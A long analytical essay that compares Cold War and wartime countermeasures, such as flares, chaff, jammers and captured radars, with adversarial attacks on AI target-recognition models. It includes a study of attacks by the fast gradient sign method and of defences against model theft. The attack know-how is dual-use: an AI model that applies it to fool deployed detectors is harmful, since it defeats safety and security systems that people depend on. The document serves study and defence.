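The first F-4 that an SA-2 shot down cost $2 million, according to Nalty. At Momyer's ratio for 1965, North Vietnam and its Soviet suppliers spent less on missiles to down such an aircraft than the aircraft cost if each missile cost less than about $111,000. At his ratio for 1967, the break-even price was about $35,000. Reliable prices for the SA-2 are hard to find, and this comparison also leaves out trained crews, radars and the cost of protecting aircraft that came home.

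From April to October 1972, the US Air Force flew 9,315 sorties in its bombing campaign against North Vietnam, but only 2,346 of them directly attacked targets. The rest supported the attacks, for example by jamming radars, dropping chaff or escorting bombers. Werrell gives a ratio of 3.4 support sorties to each attack sortie and notes that the sortie count leaves out tankers and reconnaissance aircraft. Some of the escorts were there because of enemy fighters, so missiles don't account for all of this support.

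NATO crews fired 743 anti-radiation missiles over Serbia in 1999 and, in Kopp's judgement, did very little damage. He argues that any measure of a surface-to-air missile's effectiveness should include the effort spent suppressing it and the losses suffered avoiding it. On that basis, he considers missiles the most effective part of North Vietnam's air defences. Kopp wants Western governments to take newer Russian and Chinese missiles more seriously, so he has a reason to stress these indirect effects, but the sortie figures support his general point.

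Attackers can also lose fewer aircraft per target destroyed without making missiles less accurate. American crews had flown 871 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge and lost 11 aircraft without putting it out of use. On 13 May 1972, four groups of F-4s with guided bombs brought down its western span with no losses. Werrell's totals for that year's main bombing campaign, 2,750 missiles and 46 aircraft, give about 60 missiles per aircraft downed. Elsewhere he suggests that missiles caused only about a third of 111 losses, which would raise the ratio to 74. Either figure is close enough to Momyer's 57 for 1967 to suggest that missile effectiveness changed only modestly. Crews now needed far fewer flights to destroy a target, which was the bigger change.

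Even people with access to the records disagreed about how much jamming and other electronic countermeasures had helped. Werrell cites an Air Force officer who estimated that countermeasures reduced American losses by 25 per cent and a Navy officer who estimated 80 per cent.

### The counterpart for learned systems

The nearest equivalent for a learned system is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that make the system give a wrong answer. Its inverse is the number of attempts per success, which is calculated the same way as missiles fired per aircraft downed. But unlike the missile ratio, which measures how well a weapon works despite countermeasures, the attack success rate measures how well a countermeasure works against a system.

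Counting successes is easier for researchers in a laboratory than it was for pilots over Hanoi, because researchers know the right answer for each image and can record every attempt. But they still have to decide what counts as a success. Making a detector miss a tank may be much easier than making it identify the tank as a bus. If the test includes images that the detector already got wrong, its own mistakes are counted as successful attacks. In the field, the detector's owner may never learn of many successful attacks.

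The success rate also depends on which images are used, how much the attacker may change them, and what the attacker knows about the system. A low rate may mean that the system is robust or that the attack was poor, just as a high number of missiles fired per aircraft downed may reflect good jamming or badly trained missile crews.

The number of attempts matters even more for attacks on AI systems than for missiles. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on the same image are often similar, so the true chance may be lower. A missile crew uses up a missile with each attempt and may reveal its position, whereas an attacker with a copy of the AI system can try thousands of changes to an image in private and use only one that works.

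Small samples are a problem in field trials too. Suppose testers drive a camouflaged vehicle past a camera 30 times and the detector finds it every time. At 95 per cent confidence, the detector could still miss the vehicle on nearly 10 per cent of passes.

Attack success rates also leave out the effects of attacks that fail or never happen. Analysts who fear that someone is fooling their detector may check every image by hand, losing much of the time the detector was meant to save. Engineers may make the detector harder to fool but worse at recognising ordinary vehicles, much as pilots over North Vietnam flew higher for safety and bombed less accurately. The standard that the CIA applied to the 1973 war would require testers to compare how many real targets a unit finds, and how quickly, with and without an enemy trying to fool its detector.

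## Why do heat-seeking missiles chase flares, and how were they taught not to?

A heat-seeking missile must separate its target from everything else in view, including enemy decoys, which is a simpler version of the problem a learned detector faces. The best-known example is the American Sidewinder. *Freedom's Flying Snake* dates its Cold War career from 1958. Engineers wrote the rules for all the seekers described here by hand, so it is possible to identify exactly which rule a decoy defeated.

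Warm objects give off infrared radiation, which resembles light but has wavelengths too long for people to see. An aircraft's hot metal and exhaust gas stand out against a cold sky, so a missile can follow the aircraft without transmitting anything a radar warning receiver could detect. Without a missile-warning sensor, a pilot may know about the missile only if someone spots its smoke.

### How a spinning disc finds a hot spot

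In the early design, a mirror or lens focuses the view onto a small spinning disc called a reticle, with a heat detector behind it. One half of the disc has alternating clear and opaque spokes, and the other half lets through an even 50 per cent of the radiation. If the image of a jet engine falls to one side of the centre, the detector's signal flickers while the spokes cross the image and stays steady while the plain half crosses it. The point in each turn when the flicker begins gives the engine's direction. Near the centre the spokes are too narrow to cut the image cleanly, so the flicker fades as the missile turns to point straight at the engine.

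The electronics reduce this to a signal of the form

s(t) = A · m(r) · cos(ωt − θ)

where A is the brightness of the hot spot, r its distance from the centre, m(r) the strength of the flicker at that distance, ω the disc's rate of spin and θ the direction of the spot. The missile steers to bring the signal to zero.

The spokes also gave the missile its first way to tell targets from other things. A sunlit cloud covers many spokes at once, so the amount of radiation getting through hardly changes as the disc turns. Only a small source flickers strongly, and the missile treats a small, hot source as a target. This rule screens out clouds but not flares, which are also small and hot.

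With a flare in view, the detector adds the two signals together. Near the centre, m(r) grows roughly in proportion to r, so the signals cancel when the missile points at the average position of the two sources, weighted by brightness. If the flare is B times as bright as the engine and d metres away from it, the distance from the engine to that point is

B · d / (1 + B)

In this simple model, the missile always ends up following the brighter source. If the flare is four times as bright as the engine and 50 metres behind it, the missile aims at a point 40 metres from the engine and 10 metres from the flare. As the gap widens, the engine leaves the seeker's field of view first because it is farther from the centre, and the missile follows the flare. If the flare is only half as bright as the engine, the flare leaves first.

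Getting closer helps a radar overcome jamming, but it doesn't help a heat-seeking missile distinguish an aircraft from a flare. Heat from the engine and the flare travels one way to the missile, from nearly the same place, so the ratio of their intensities is about the same at 5 km as at 500 metres. This kind of seeker therefore has no burn-through range, and its designer has to find some other difference between a flare and an aircraft.

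### The SA-7 and the longer tailpipe

According to the CIA, the Egyptian troops who crossed the Suez Canal in October 1973 carried many shoulder-fired SA-7s. The SA-7 flew towards the hottest part of an aircraft, which on a Skyhawk was the tailpipe.

Doyle reports that 26 Skyhawks hit by SA-7s returned to Israeli airfields. By the same American figures, Israel lost 53 Skyhawks to all causes, and would have lost 79 if those hits had been fatal. The warhead was small and usually damaged only the tail. The missile was also slow, and the A-4N, a Skyhawk version with a top speed of about 1,020 km/h, suffered comparatively few losses to it.

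Israel responded by lengthening the Skyhawk's tailpipe, so that the missile would still fly to the hottest part but explode farther back. Living Order (2016), a blog that retells the memories of the Israeli pilot Giora Ben Dov, describes the first attempt. Technicians in his squadron built an extension onto a Skyhawk that an SA-7 had hit. The extension came off when Ben Dov ran the plane down the runway at full throttle without taking off. Later versions held, and the longer pipe became standard on the Skyhawk.

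The two accounts differ on what the pipe was meant to protect. Doyle mentions the engine, while Ben Dov mentions a cylinder near the tailpipe that controlled the aircraft's pitch. Losing the cylinder often caused a crash. A longer pipe could have protected both. Work on the pipe continued after the war, so it probably did little to save the 26 aircraft that survived. Those aircraft are also a biased sample, because mechanics could inspect only the ones that came back, and the most dangerous hits were on the others.

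The blog also presents chaff as a countermeasure to the same missile, and credits the Israeli company Rafael with getting 60 chaff units ready within ten days. These may have helped against radar-guided missiles, but chaff does not mislead a heat seeker.

The longer tailpipe did not affect the missile's sensor, so strictly speaking it was not a countermeasure. Israeli engineers knew where the missile would go, and they used the tailpipe to change which part of the aircraft it damaged. This would not help against a missile that aimed at the middle of the aircraft.

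### Five features, five replies

*History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* lists several features that seekers can use to reject flares, each of which leads to a rule that an engineer can state in a sentence.

A missile can detect a flare by how quickly it brightens. A flare reaches full power in a fraction of a second, while an engine's output usually changes more slowly. Engineers can program the missile to stop steering by its detector for a moment if the signal rises too fast, and to hold its course until the flare has dropped out of view. Aircrews can get around this by releasing flares before the enemy fires, so that the seeker never registers a sudden jump. Manufacturers can also make flares that brighten gradually, although a slow flare may be too far behind the aircraft by the time it is bright enough to decoy the missile.

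The rule also carries a risk for the missile. If the missile flies without its detector for one second, an aircraft turning at 5 g ends up about 25 metres from its predicted position. A pilot who lights his afterburner may trigger the rule without releasing a flare.

Temperature is harder to disguise. A seeker can estimate it by comparing the radiation at two wavelengths, which engineers call a two-colour comparison. For an ideal hot body, the radiation at wavelength λ (in micrometres) and temperature T (in kelvin) is proportional to

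1 / (λ⁵ · (e^(14,388 / λT) − 1))

To use round temperatures for illustration, an engine at 900 K is about 0.6 times as bright at 2 micrometres as at 4, while a flare at 2,000 K is about 4.5 times as bright at 2 micrometres as at 4. These ratios don't depend on the size of the source, and distance changes them little, so the missile can reject anything with a ratio far above an engine's.

The same formula shows why changing the detector helped even without this rule. At 2 micrometres, a patch of the flare is about 83 times as bright as an equal patch of the engine, but at 4 micrometres it is only about 11 times as bright. Cooled indium antimonide detectors work at the longer wavelengths and can also pick up the exhaust plume, so the missile no longer has to attack from behind. *The Sidewinder Story* (Kopp, 1994) describes the detector of this type in the AIM-9L and AIM-9M Sidewinders as "all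 aspect".

Flare makers responded with materials that burn at lower temperatures, or whose hot gases radiate in the same bands as jet exhaust. A cooler flare is usually dimmer, so matching a jet's colour more closely can reduce the brightness that a flare needs to work. Missile designers could then choose a different pair of bands. Later versions of the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired missile, compare infrared with ultraviolet, where a flare still looks different from a jet engine.

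A flare's motion also distinguishes it from an aircraft. An ordinary flare has no engine, and the air slows it quickly. If it is 100 metres behind the aircraft after one second, the gap is nearly 3 degrees when viewed from a missile 2 km off to the side. Viewed from directly behind, the flare and the aircraft are almost in line, separated only by gravity and the push that ejected the flare. Gravity pulls the flare down about 5 metres in the first second, which is 0.14 degrees at the same distance. Motion is therefore least useful for identifying flares from behind, where early missiles had to attack. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* also lists the flare's position above or below the target as a clue. Countermeasures include flares with small motors or fins that keep pace with the aircraft, and flares fired in several directions, so that no one direction marks out a decoy.

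Scanning seekers avoid the averaging that made flares effective. The seeker sweeps a narrow field of view through a pattern, such as a set of overlapping loops, rather than taking in the whole field at once. The aircraft and the flare then produce pulses at different moments, so the electronics can keep the pulse closest to the aircraft's expected position and discard the rest.

But a scanning seeker and a spinning disc both turn the target's position into timing, and a jammer can corrupt that timing without looking like an aircraft. One such jammer is a lamp on the aircraft that flickers at close to the seeker's rate. Its false signal adds to the true one, so the missile calculates the wrong direction. The lamp's designer needs to know roughly what rate the enemy's seekers use. Against a seeker with a different rate, the lamp may do nothing or even give the missile a brighter source to follow,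 much as noise jamming helps a missile that homes on jamming.

A lamp that shines in all directions also wastes most of its power. Directed infrared countermeasures use sensors to detect the approaching missile and a turret to keep a laser pointed at its seeker. Concentrating the same power from half the sky into a beam half a degree wide makes it about 100,000 times as intense. But the laser only works if the system detects the missile and tracks it accurately, whereas a lamp can simply stay on.

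Imaging seekers take a picture with a grid of detectors, so they have no spinning disc for the lamp to imitate, and the missile's computer can use the shapes in the picture. Shape is useful only at short range. If each detector covers half a thousandth of a radian, a 15-metre aircraft spans three detectors at 10 km, where it looks much like a flare, and 30 detectors at 1 km, where its wings begin to show. This restores something like a burn-through range, but one that depends on the sharpness of the picture instead of the strength of the signal. Aircraft counter these seekers with decoys that burn as a broad cloud and hide the aircraft's outline, and with lasers strong enough to dazzle the detectors.

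Designers can combine these rules so that a flare has to satisfy all of them. It is difficult to fit a flare into a small cartridge if it must brighten slowly, burn cool, keep up with a jet and look as large as one. But the real aircraft has to satisfy every rule too. If four independent rules each reject the true target 5 per cent of the time, at least one of them will reject it nearly 19 per cent of the time. Designers therefore have a reason to set the limits no tighter than they think the enemy's flares require, which means they need to know what those flares are like.

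### The wrong flares

In the 1980s the US Air Force found that it had set those limits using the wrong flares. John Manclark told this story to the journalist Bill Sweetman in 2012, and The National Interest's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* (2017) repeats it. Manclark had commanded the 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron, a secret unit that flew Soviet MiG fighters in Nevada.

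The CIA had given the squadron a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan, and the mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 within four hours. In 1987 the squadron tested the Soviet flares against the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder missile designed to reject flares. The missile had homed in on the aircraft when American flares were used, but by Manclark's account it followed the Soviet flares instead.

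Manclark blamed the failure on differences in burn time, intensity and separation. The Soviet flares were also dirty, and no two looked the same. That variety may have mattered as much as the average difference from American flares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American flares always take 0.1 seconds to reach full brightness and an engine never takes less than 0.5. A designer who makes the missile reject anything that brightens in under 0.2 seconds will catch every American flare and never reject an engine. A limit of 0.45 seconds would do equally well in his tests, so they can't show him which is better. If Soviet flares take anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, with every value equally likely, the 0.2-second limit will let two-thirds of them through, while the 0.45-second limit will catch them all.

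Manclark's story is limited evidence, because he was recalling events 25 years old and doesn't give the number of trials or make clear whether pilots fired missiles or only watched where the seekers pointed. His position is well documented. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg* says he oversaw the MiG programme from 1985 to 1987, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG* shows him with the squadron and one of its MiG-21s in about 1986. He also said that the AIM-9P was just the example he could discuss, because it had left service, and that the same thing had happened with weapons still in use. He added that whenever the Americans built a simulator of a Soviet missile system, the real one turned out to be different.

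The Air Force had run the reverse test much earlier. FTD (1974), a report from its Foreign Technology Division, covers flight trials of standard American flares against the Atoll, a Soviet heat-seeking missile. The testers used the same flares against American Falcon missiles, which let them check how well an American missile could stand in for a Soviet one. They also set up missile guidance units on the ground, one of them from an early Sidewinder, to compare their performance against a low-flying C-130 transport. These trials concerned the safety of American aircraft. Testing whether American missiles would hit Soviet aircraft required Soviet flares, and by Manclark's account the unpleasant answer came 13 years later.

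A more recent miss is harder to explain. In June 2017, an American F/A-18E fired a Sidewinder at a Syrian Su-22 from about half a mile away. The missile missed, and the pilot destroyed the aircraft with a radar-guided one. The National Interest attributes the miss to the Su-22's flares and suggests that the AIM-9X, the newest Sidewinder, may have had the AIM-9P's weakness. But the Pentagon had released no details, and the magazine could identify the missile only as "likely" an AIM-9X. Missiles also miss for many other reasons. By the magazine's figures, only 29 of the 187 Sidewinders fired during Rolling Thunder hit their targets.

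### Is a flare an adversarial example?

A flare closely resembles an adversarial example in some ways. The enemy designs it to make a recognition system give a wrong answer that a person looking at the same scene would seldom give. One design can also fool many missiles, because all the simple seekers follow the same rule about small, hot sources. Adversarial examples can likewise transfer from one model to another, though the cause is less obvious.

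The AIM-9P's failure fits the comparison less well, because nothing in Manclark's account suggests that Soviet engineers knew how the missile rejected flares. They had made flares to mislead heat-seeking missiles in general, and differences in the flares' design and manufacture were enough to defeat the AIM-9P's flare rejection. The failure was closer to an ordinary mismatch between the examples used to build a system and the inputs it receives in service. Learned systems are prone to this fault, but the AIM-9P shows that systems designed by hand can have it too.

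It also counts slightly against the prediction that knowledge of enemy equipment drives each round. The designer of a flickering lamp needs that knowledge, but the Soviet flares apparently beat the AIM-9P without it. It was the Americans who needed to know more about their opponent's equipment, and they learned much of it from a single dispenser.

The missile differs most clearly from a learned system in how engineers could respond to a failure. Manclark could name three features that had fooled the missile. Engineers could measure each of them on the Soviet flares, move the limits and estimate how many real targets the new limits would reject. They could also work out how flare makers would probably respond, because a flare can differ from an aircraft in fairly few physical ways, and the flare makers knew them too. A neural network may learn to rely on features that no engineer chose, so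 its developers may have no comparable list to consult.

The AIM-9P's designers knew exactly which rules they had written, which made the fault easier to repair but no easier to notice. The missile passed its tests against American flares, and the fault was discovered only after a Soviet aircraft crashed in Afghanistan and someone recovered its flare dispenser.

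## What does captured equipment give the side that takes it?

The Soviet flare dispenser was valuable because the Americans could load it, fire it and measure the results. Armed forces also study enemy equipment they haven't captured by recording its signals from a distance, questioning prisoners and defectors, and reading captured or decoded documents.

A recording of a radar's signal shows its frequency and the length and rate of its pulses. Listeners can make new recordings every day, and the enemy may never notice. But they learn only about the settings the radar crew is using, and they can't detect a device that receives without transmitting. Goldberg (1968), in *Quality Elint*, an article in a CIA journal, writes that signals became harder to measure as radars began to operate in more complex ways, partly to resist countermeasures.

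Captured hardware fills many of these gaps, because engineers can open a receiver and see which signals it accepts and which it filters out. People can explain how crews use the equipment, though they may be mistaken or lying.

### A receiver from the beam war, 1940

In autumn 1940, the German bomber unit Kampfgruppe 100 found British cities at night using a system of radio beams called X-Gerät. One beam marked the route, and others crossed it to mark the distance left to the target. The British built a jammer called Bromide, but one on the bombers' route had no effect on the night of 14 November, when the unit led the attack on Coventry that killed more than 500 people.

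British officers then examined a captured X-Gerät receiver. The British jammer had probably been on the right radio frequency, but it carried a 1,500-hertz tone, copied from an older German system, instead of the 2,000-hertz tone that X-Gerät used, so filters in the receiver could separate the two. Engineers corrected the tone as a top priority. Later raids did less concentrated damage, which British intelligence attributed to the correction.

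A speaker in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, a collection of talks on the RAF's experience, had told the story that way too. Then he went to a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100 and asked half a dozen former radio operators about the jamming. None remembered hearing it. Hubert Langerfeld, who had set up the beams, explained that the Germans had expected jamming, so they switched on decoy beams early and tuned them conspicuously. They usually switched on the real beams only minutes before the first bombers arrived. The unit's raid reports record effective jamming only four times, first in December 1940 and last in May 1941. The speaker says Coventry was destroyed mainly because of a full moon, clear weather, timbered buildings and weak gun defences, a combination that later raids lacked.

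The captured receiver gave the British good evidence about its filters, but they couldn't learn from it when the Germans would switch on the beams. Decoded messages gave the beams' directions so precisely that the alignment error at 160 km would have been less than 4 metres, which led British intelligence to greatly overestimate how accurately the crews could bomb.

### Bruneval, 1942

On the night of 27 February 1942, British paratroopers raided a German radar site at Bruneval in Normandy and took away parts of a Würzburg, the radar that tracked bombers for guns and fighters. Britain's Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE) studied the parts. In a note published with TRE's *Final Technical Report on the German RDF Equipment Captured at Bruneval*, Hans Jucker points out how well the Germans had designed the receiver. A receiver that accepts too wide a band lets in unnecessary noise,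 while one that accepts too narrow a band loses part of the echo. The best bandwidth is roughly

B = 1 / τ

where τ is the length of the pulse. A pulse of 2 microseconds, for example, calls for about 500 kilohertz. The Würzburg came close to this ideal before anyone had published the theory. A jammer's designer could use the same figure to work out how narrow a band to fill.

The website that hosts the transcript warns that some details in the report are wrong, apparently because prisoners had given false or distorted information.

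Writers disagree about what the raid achieved. WW2 Days' *Allied Rewards Likely from Radar Station Raid* says it let the Allies test chaff sizes and jamming tactics on a real Würzburg. MiGFlug's *The Bruneval Raid*, a company blog, says it contributed directly to the decision to use Window. The raid may have made planners more confident that Window would work, but they still feared the Germans would copy it, and that fear delayed its use until July 1943.

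Jonathan Boff, in *What did Britain really gain from the daring 1942 Bruneval raid?*, sees little improvement in Bomber Command's casualties as a result of the raid. That is hard to dispute for the 17 months between the raid and the first use of Window. Jack Furner, an RAF navigator who spoke at the *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, recalls that Bomber Command still had no jammer for the Würzburg in mid-1943.

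### The night fighter at Woodbridge, 1944

At 4.25 a.m. on 13 July 1944, a German Ju 88 night fighter landed at Woodbridge in Suffolk. Its crew had flown in the opposite direction to the one intended, were almost out of fuel and thought they were near Berlin. Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge* reproduces the British intelligence report on the aircraft, dated three days later.

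The aircraft carried an SN-2 radar, which the Window strips then in use could not jam. The investigators found that it operated at about 90 megahertz. The strips dropped over Hamburg were 30 cm long, half the wavelength of a radar near 500 megahertz. At 90 megahertz the wavelength is 3.3 metres, so a simple strip has to be about 1.7 metres long. According to History of War's *Junkers Ju 88 as a night fighter*, the RAF changed the length of its strips to counter the SN-2. Back to Normandy, a minor source, says British scientists could jam the radar within weeks.

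The second discovery was Flensburg, a device that guided the fighter towards the transmissions of Monica, a radar that British bombers carried to warn of fighters behind them. Flensburg had only a receiver and a display, so it gave off no signal for British listeners to record. Once the British had the aircraft, the RAF simply removed Monica from its bombers.

Aircrew Remembered credits the changes that followed with saving many thousands of aircrew. The changes probably saved some, but Bomber Command's losses fell in 1944 for other reasons too, so it is hard to estimate how many.

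The crew of an earlier Ju 88 had defected with their aircraft. According to the RAF Museum's *Junkers Ju88 R1*, they radioed a false report of an engine fire and descended to sea level to get below German radar. One of them, Schmitt, had apparently been passing information to the Allies since 1940. A defecting crew can also explain how its squadron uses the aircraft, which the lost crew at Woodbridge had no reason to do.

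### Drones sent to be shot at, 1965–66

According to the CIA's *Elint Vigil Unmanned*, the Americans most wanted the signals from the SA-2 missile's tracking beacon and its proximity fuze, a small radar that sets off the warhead near the target. A jammer that imitates the fuze's echo can make the warhead explode too early to do damage.

The fuze signal was difficult to record because a receiver had to be next to the explosion and pass on its data before the blast destroyed it. According to Nalty, a command from the ground armed the warhead about 300 metres before the predicted meeting point. At nearly four times the speed of sound, the missile covered that distance in roughly a quarter of a second.

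The US Air Force fitted its drones with a reflector to make them conspicuous on radar. The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers* reports that nobody fired at the first one. Missiles destroyed the next two, on 20 October and 6 November 1965, but the drones had picked up only some of the signals and none from the fuze. The manufacturer found that the drones' electronics were overheating, and the one remaining drone went back to the United States for repair.

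According to Vietnam Air Losses' *The SA-2 SAM (Jul 1965)*, a drone flight over North Vietnam on 13 February 1966 supplied data on the SA-2 missile's fuze, final guidance signals and warhead explosion. Engineers used data from this and later flights to build countermeasures into fighters and B-52s. The Americans began jamming the missile's beacon in December 1967, but the published accounts don't specify how much of the jammer's design was based on the drones' data.

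The recordings were also limited to the SA-2 versions fired at drones over Hanoi, and a better receiver would not have changed that. The CIA article notes that North Vietnam had older versions, while the newer ones were still in the Soviet Union and a few allied countries.

### Equipment from the Middle East, 1969 and 1973

In December 1969, during the War of Attrition, Israeli troops seized an Egyptian radar and flew it home by helicopter. Soviet Hammer (2015), a blog and a weak source, says that American laboratories received an Egyptian radar station and a MiG flown out by an Iraqi defector so that engineers could devise countermeasures. It does not report any results, and studying a 1969 radar could not have prepared Israel for the SA-6 missile system.

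Israel captured more equipment in the next war. On 22 October 1973, two days before the fighting ended, Henry Kissinger questioned Israel's air force commander about captured SA-6 equipment. According to Doyle, an American survey team then went to Israel with a "shopping list". The team gave special attention to the SA-3, SA-6 and SA-7 because American crews had rarely or never faced these missiles in Vietnam. It was to examine captured weapons and choose items to ship home, with help from a technical intelligence team already in Israel.

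The Americans obtained SA-7s and tested them against aircraft still in development, including the A-10 and F-15. According to some reports, they also received SA-6 equipment. Unlike the hurried work on the Ju 88, these tests could inform changes to new aircraft before squadrons flew them in combat. The survey team's report was still unavailable when Doyle wrote, so outsiders can't trace particular changes to particular captured parts.

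| What was obtained | Time until a countermeasure | How long it worked |
|---|---|---|
| X-Gerät receiver, 1940 | Weeks for the corrected jammer | Rarely effective: four occasions by May 1941 |
| Würzburg parts, February 1942 | 17 months to Window, for reasons unrelated to the parts | About half a year of clear advantage |
| Ju 88 with SN-2 and Flensburg, July 1944 | Weeks | No clear end date; the RAF used Window of various lengths until the war ended |
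| SA-2 signals, February 1966 | 22 months to beacon jamming | Up to 5 years, mostly without heavy bombing |
| Egyptian radar, December 1969 | Not public | Unknown; the SA-6 was a new problem by 1973 |
| SA-7 missiles, late 1973 | Not public | Unknown |

The Ju 88 produced the quickest results that lasted, because the RAF already had a countermeasure and needed only to change its length. When engineers instead have to invent a jammer and fit it to a fleet, knowing the enemy's frequency from the first day saves only part of the time that work takes.

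### Settings kept for war

Armed forces know that enemies intercept their signals and collect wrecks, so they keep some settings in reserve. A wartime reserve mode is a way of operating a radar, radio or jammer that its owner avoids using until war, or until a critical moment in one. It may be a frequency, a pulse pattern or a way of processing echoes. An enemy who has recorded years of exercises will have no example of it, and his warning receivers may not recognise it. The German decoy beams of 1940 applied a similar idea to timing. The British could have studied the receiver for months without learning which beams were real.

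A reserve mode loses much of its value once crews use it, because the enemy can then record the signal. Crews therefore get little practice with it before a war. They can rehearse in a simulator or a shielded building, but some faults may appear only in battle, and friendly forces may not recognise the signal.

If engineers build a transmitter's operating mode into its circuits, anyone who captures an intact set can find it. Engineers can instead keep the settings in software that crews load before a mission and that the set erases when it loses power. Even then, an enemy with the hardware can measure which frequencies the transmitter can reach.

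### What the attacker knows about a model

Like Flensburg, a learned system that looks for targets in camera images doesn't need to transmit anything, so an enemy can't learn its settings just by recording signals from a distance. Those settings are its weights, and a drone that runs its own target-recognition model carries all of them over enemy territory.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing them. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. They trained a simple neural network that classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The attacker then altered 10,000 pictures that the network had never seen, using a standard technique called the fast gradient sign method:

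x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

To alter a picture, the attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount, each in the direction that increases the network's error. The sign of the error's gradient gives that direction. An attacker without the network's weights has to use a substitute network's gradient.

The study tested an attacker at five levels of knowledge. Without the training data, he collected his own. When he didn't know the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), he had to work from an incorrect guess.

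| What the attacker has | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with its weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

The attacker who knew nothing specific cut the network's accuracy to 18 per cent, only a little better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing at random among ten equally common classes. He did about 85 per cent as much damage as the attacker who had stolen the network. When the researchers heavily blurred his training pictures to imitate a different camera, the network's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent.

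Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the weights and the training data first, but their numbers support this only weakly. An attacker who already had the data and the architecture gained only two more points by stealing the weights, and the architecture alone helped the attacker as much as the data alone. In a note, they call the advantage from such details minor and advise weighing it against the downsides of secrecy.

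They also warn that the model and data are simplistic and that results will vary from case to case, and they urge the Pentagon to repeat the test on models it actually uses. They suggest the attacker may have found it unusually easy to train a close substitute because CIFAR-10's pictures are so alike. The main text describes a network with 64 hidden layers, but a note describes one with three layers, so it's unclear how wrong the attacker's guess about the architecture was. In every case the attacker could change each pixel directly, which an enemy using paint and netting cannot do.

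### Why spare models disappoint

One defence against model theft resembles a wartime reserve mode. The owner divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, puts one into service and holds back the others. If an enemy steals the model in service, the owner replaces it with a spare, and the enemy must again attack a model it has never seen.

The data has to be divided because a spare trained on the same data with the same architecture would be too similar to the original. This is close to the second case in the table, where attacks made on a substitute of this kind still lowered the network's score by 63 points.

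But dividing the data makes every model weaker. In the same tests, three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10 to 12 per cent accuracy when attacked by someone who had neither the data nor the architecture, while one model trained on all the data kept 18 per cent. The owner therefore loses 6 to 8 points of accuracy until someone steals a model, and gains 2 to 4 points after that. On these figures, shelving is worthwhile only if the chance that the enemy has the model is above roughly 60 to 80 per cent, even if the owner always notices the theft at once. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise it only where theft is very likely. All these accuracies are close to guessing, so neither option would leave the owner with a useful classifier.

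Scrambling each picture by a secret rule before it reached the model worked better against attacks, whatever the attacker knew about the model. It also reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent, because such models rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels. A drone would have to carry the rule to use it, so an enemy who captured the drone might also get the rule.

### Does capture matter less, or more?

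Captured equipment may matter less in AI competition than it did in radar, because an attack developed on one model can work on another. The British could not cut Window to the right length for the SN-2 radar without knowing its frequency, and a wrong guess would have achieved little. In the RAND test, an attacker who guessed wrong about the architecture and used his own data still did most of the possible damage. If military models behave the same way, keeping drones out of enemy hands would protect their owners less than they might hope, because the enemy could prepare attacks without capturing one. This would count against the prediction that knowledge of enemy equipment drives each round.

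A stolen model may give an attacker more than a captured aircraft does, because he can run far more tests on it. The Ju 88 was one aircraft, and each radar trial on it took a flight, whereas copies of a stolen model can run on thousands of computers at once, and its owner sees none of the tests. The attacker can try different patterns, angles and lighting, discard the failures and use only the best design in the field. Without the model, he may have an attack that usually works but can't tell in advance which vehicles it will hide. The RAND test doesn't measure this advantage, because it applied one standard attack to each picture without searching for a better one.

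Which reading fits better probably depends on the sensor. Anyone can collect ordinary photographs of trucks, so it should be fairly easy to build a substitute for a model that recognises them. Images from an unusual infrared or radar sensor are much harder to get, and a captured weapon that uses one would supply both the model and the sensor needed to make more training data.

Retraining doesn't necessarily end the thief's advantage either. If the owner keeps the same architecture and most of the same data, the stolen model is still a close substitute for the new one, and the thief can use it to develop new attacks.

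Designers can make theft harder by encrypting the model's weights and having the processor erase the key if someone opens the case. But the drone needs the key in flight, so the protection depends on hardware that the enemy may be able to take apart with plenty of time. If the drone still works, the enemy may not need the weights, because they can show its camera a series of pictures, record its responses, and use them to train a better substitute. Keeping the model at a base avoids both problems, but the drone then depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

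## Do general radar designs outlast fixes for particular threats?

After the RAF examined the captured Ju 88, it cut its chaff to a length that worked against the SN-2 radar. This was a specific fix, which works only while the enemy keeps using the device it targets. A general design changes what a radar measures, so that a whole class of attacks stops working whatever jammer the enemy builds.

American naval engineers tried both general radar designs and fixes for particular threats during the Cold War. *Fleet Air Defense*, a 1992 article by Hyatt, describes their work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which developed anti-aircraft missiles for the US Navy. Hyatt joined APL in 1956 and helped design some of the guidance he praises, so he is well informed but not neutral.

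### Patches for single jammers

Many early missiles and tracking radars found a target's direction by rotating their beam around it and timing the rise and fall of the echo, much as a heat-seeking missile does with its spinning disc. They had the same weakness, because a jammer whose signal rose and fell at about the rotation rate could send the missile the wrong way. Home-on-jam, in which the missile steers toward the jammer's signal, did not solve this because the missile found the jammer's direction by the same method.

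Some missiles used one circuit to follow an echo and another to follow jamming, and needed time to switch between them. A jammer that blinked on and off at the right rate could leave these missiles with almost no guidance.

The missiles' designers responded with pieces of logic that each countered one pattern of jamming. Hyatt calls this approach "doomed to failure" and says the fixes often created more problems than they solved. The fixes also came late, because designers across the Pentagon's programmes usually considered jamming only near the end of a project, when they had to work around finished hardware.

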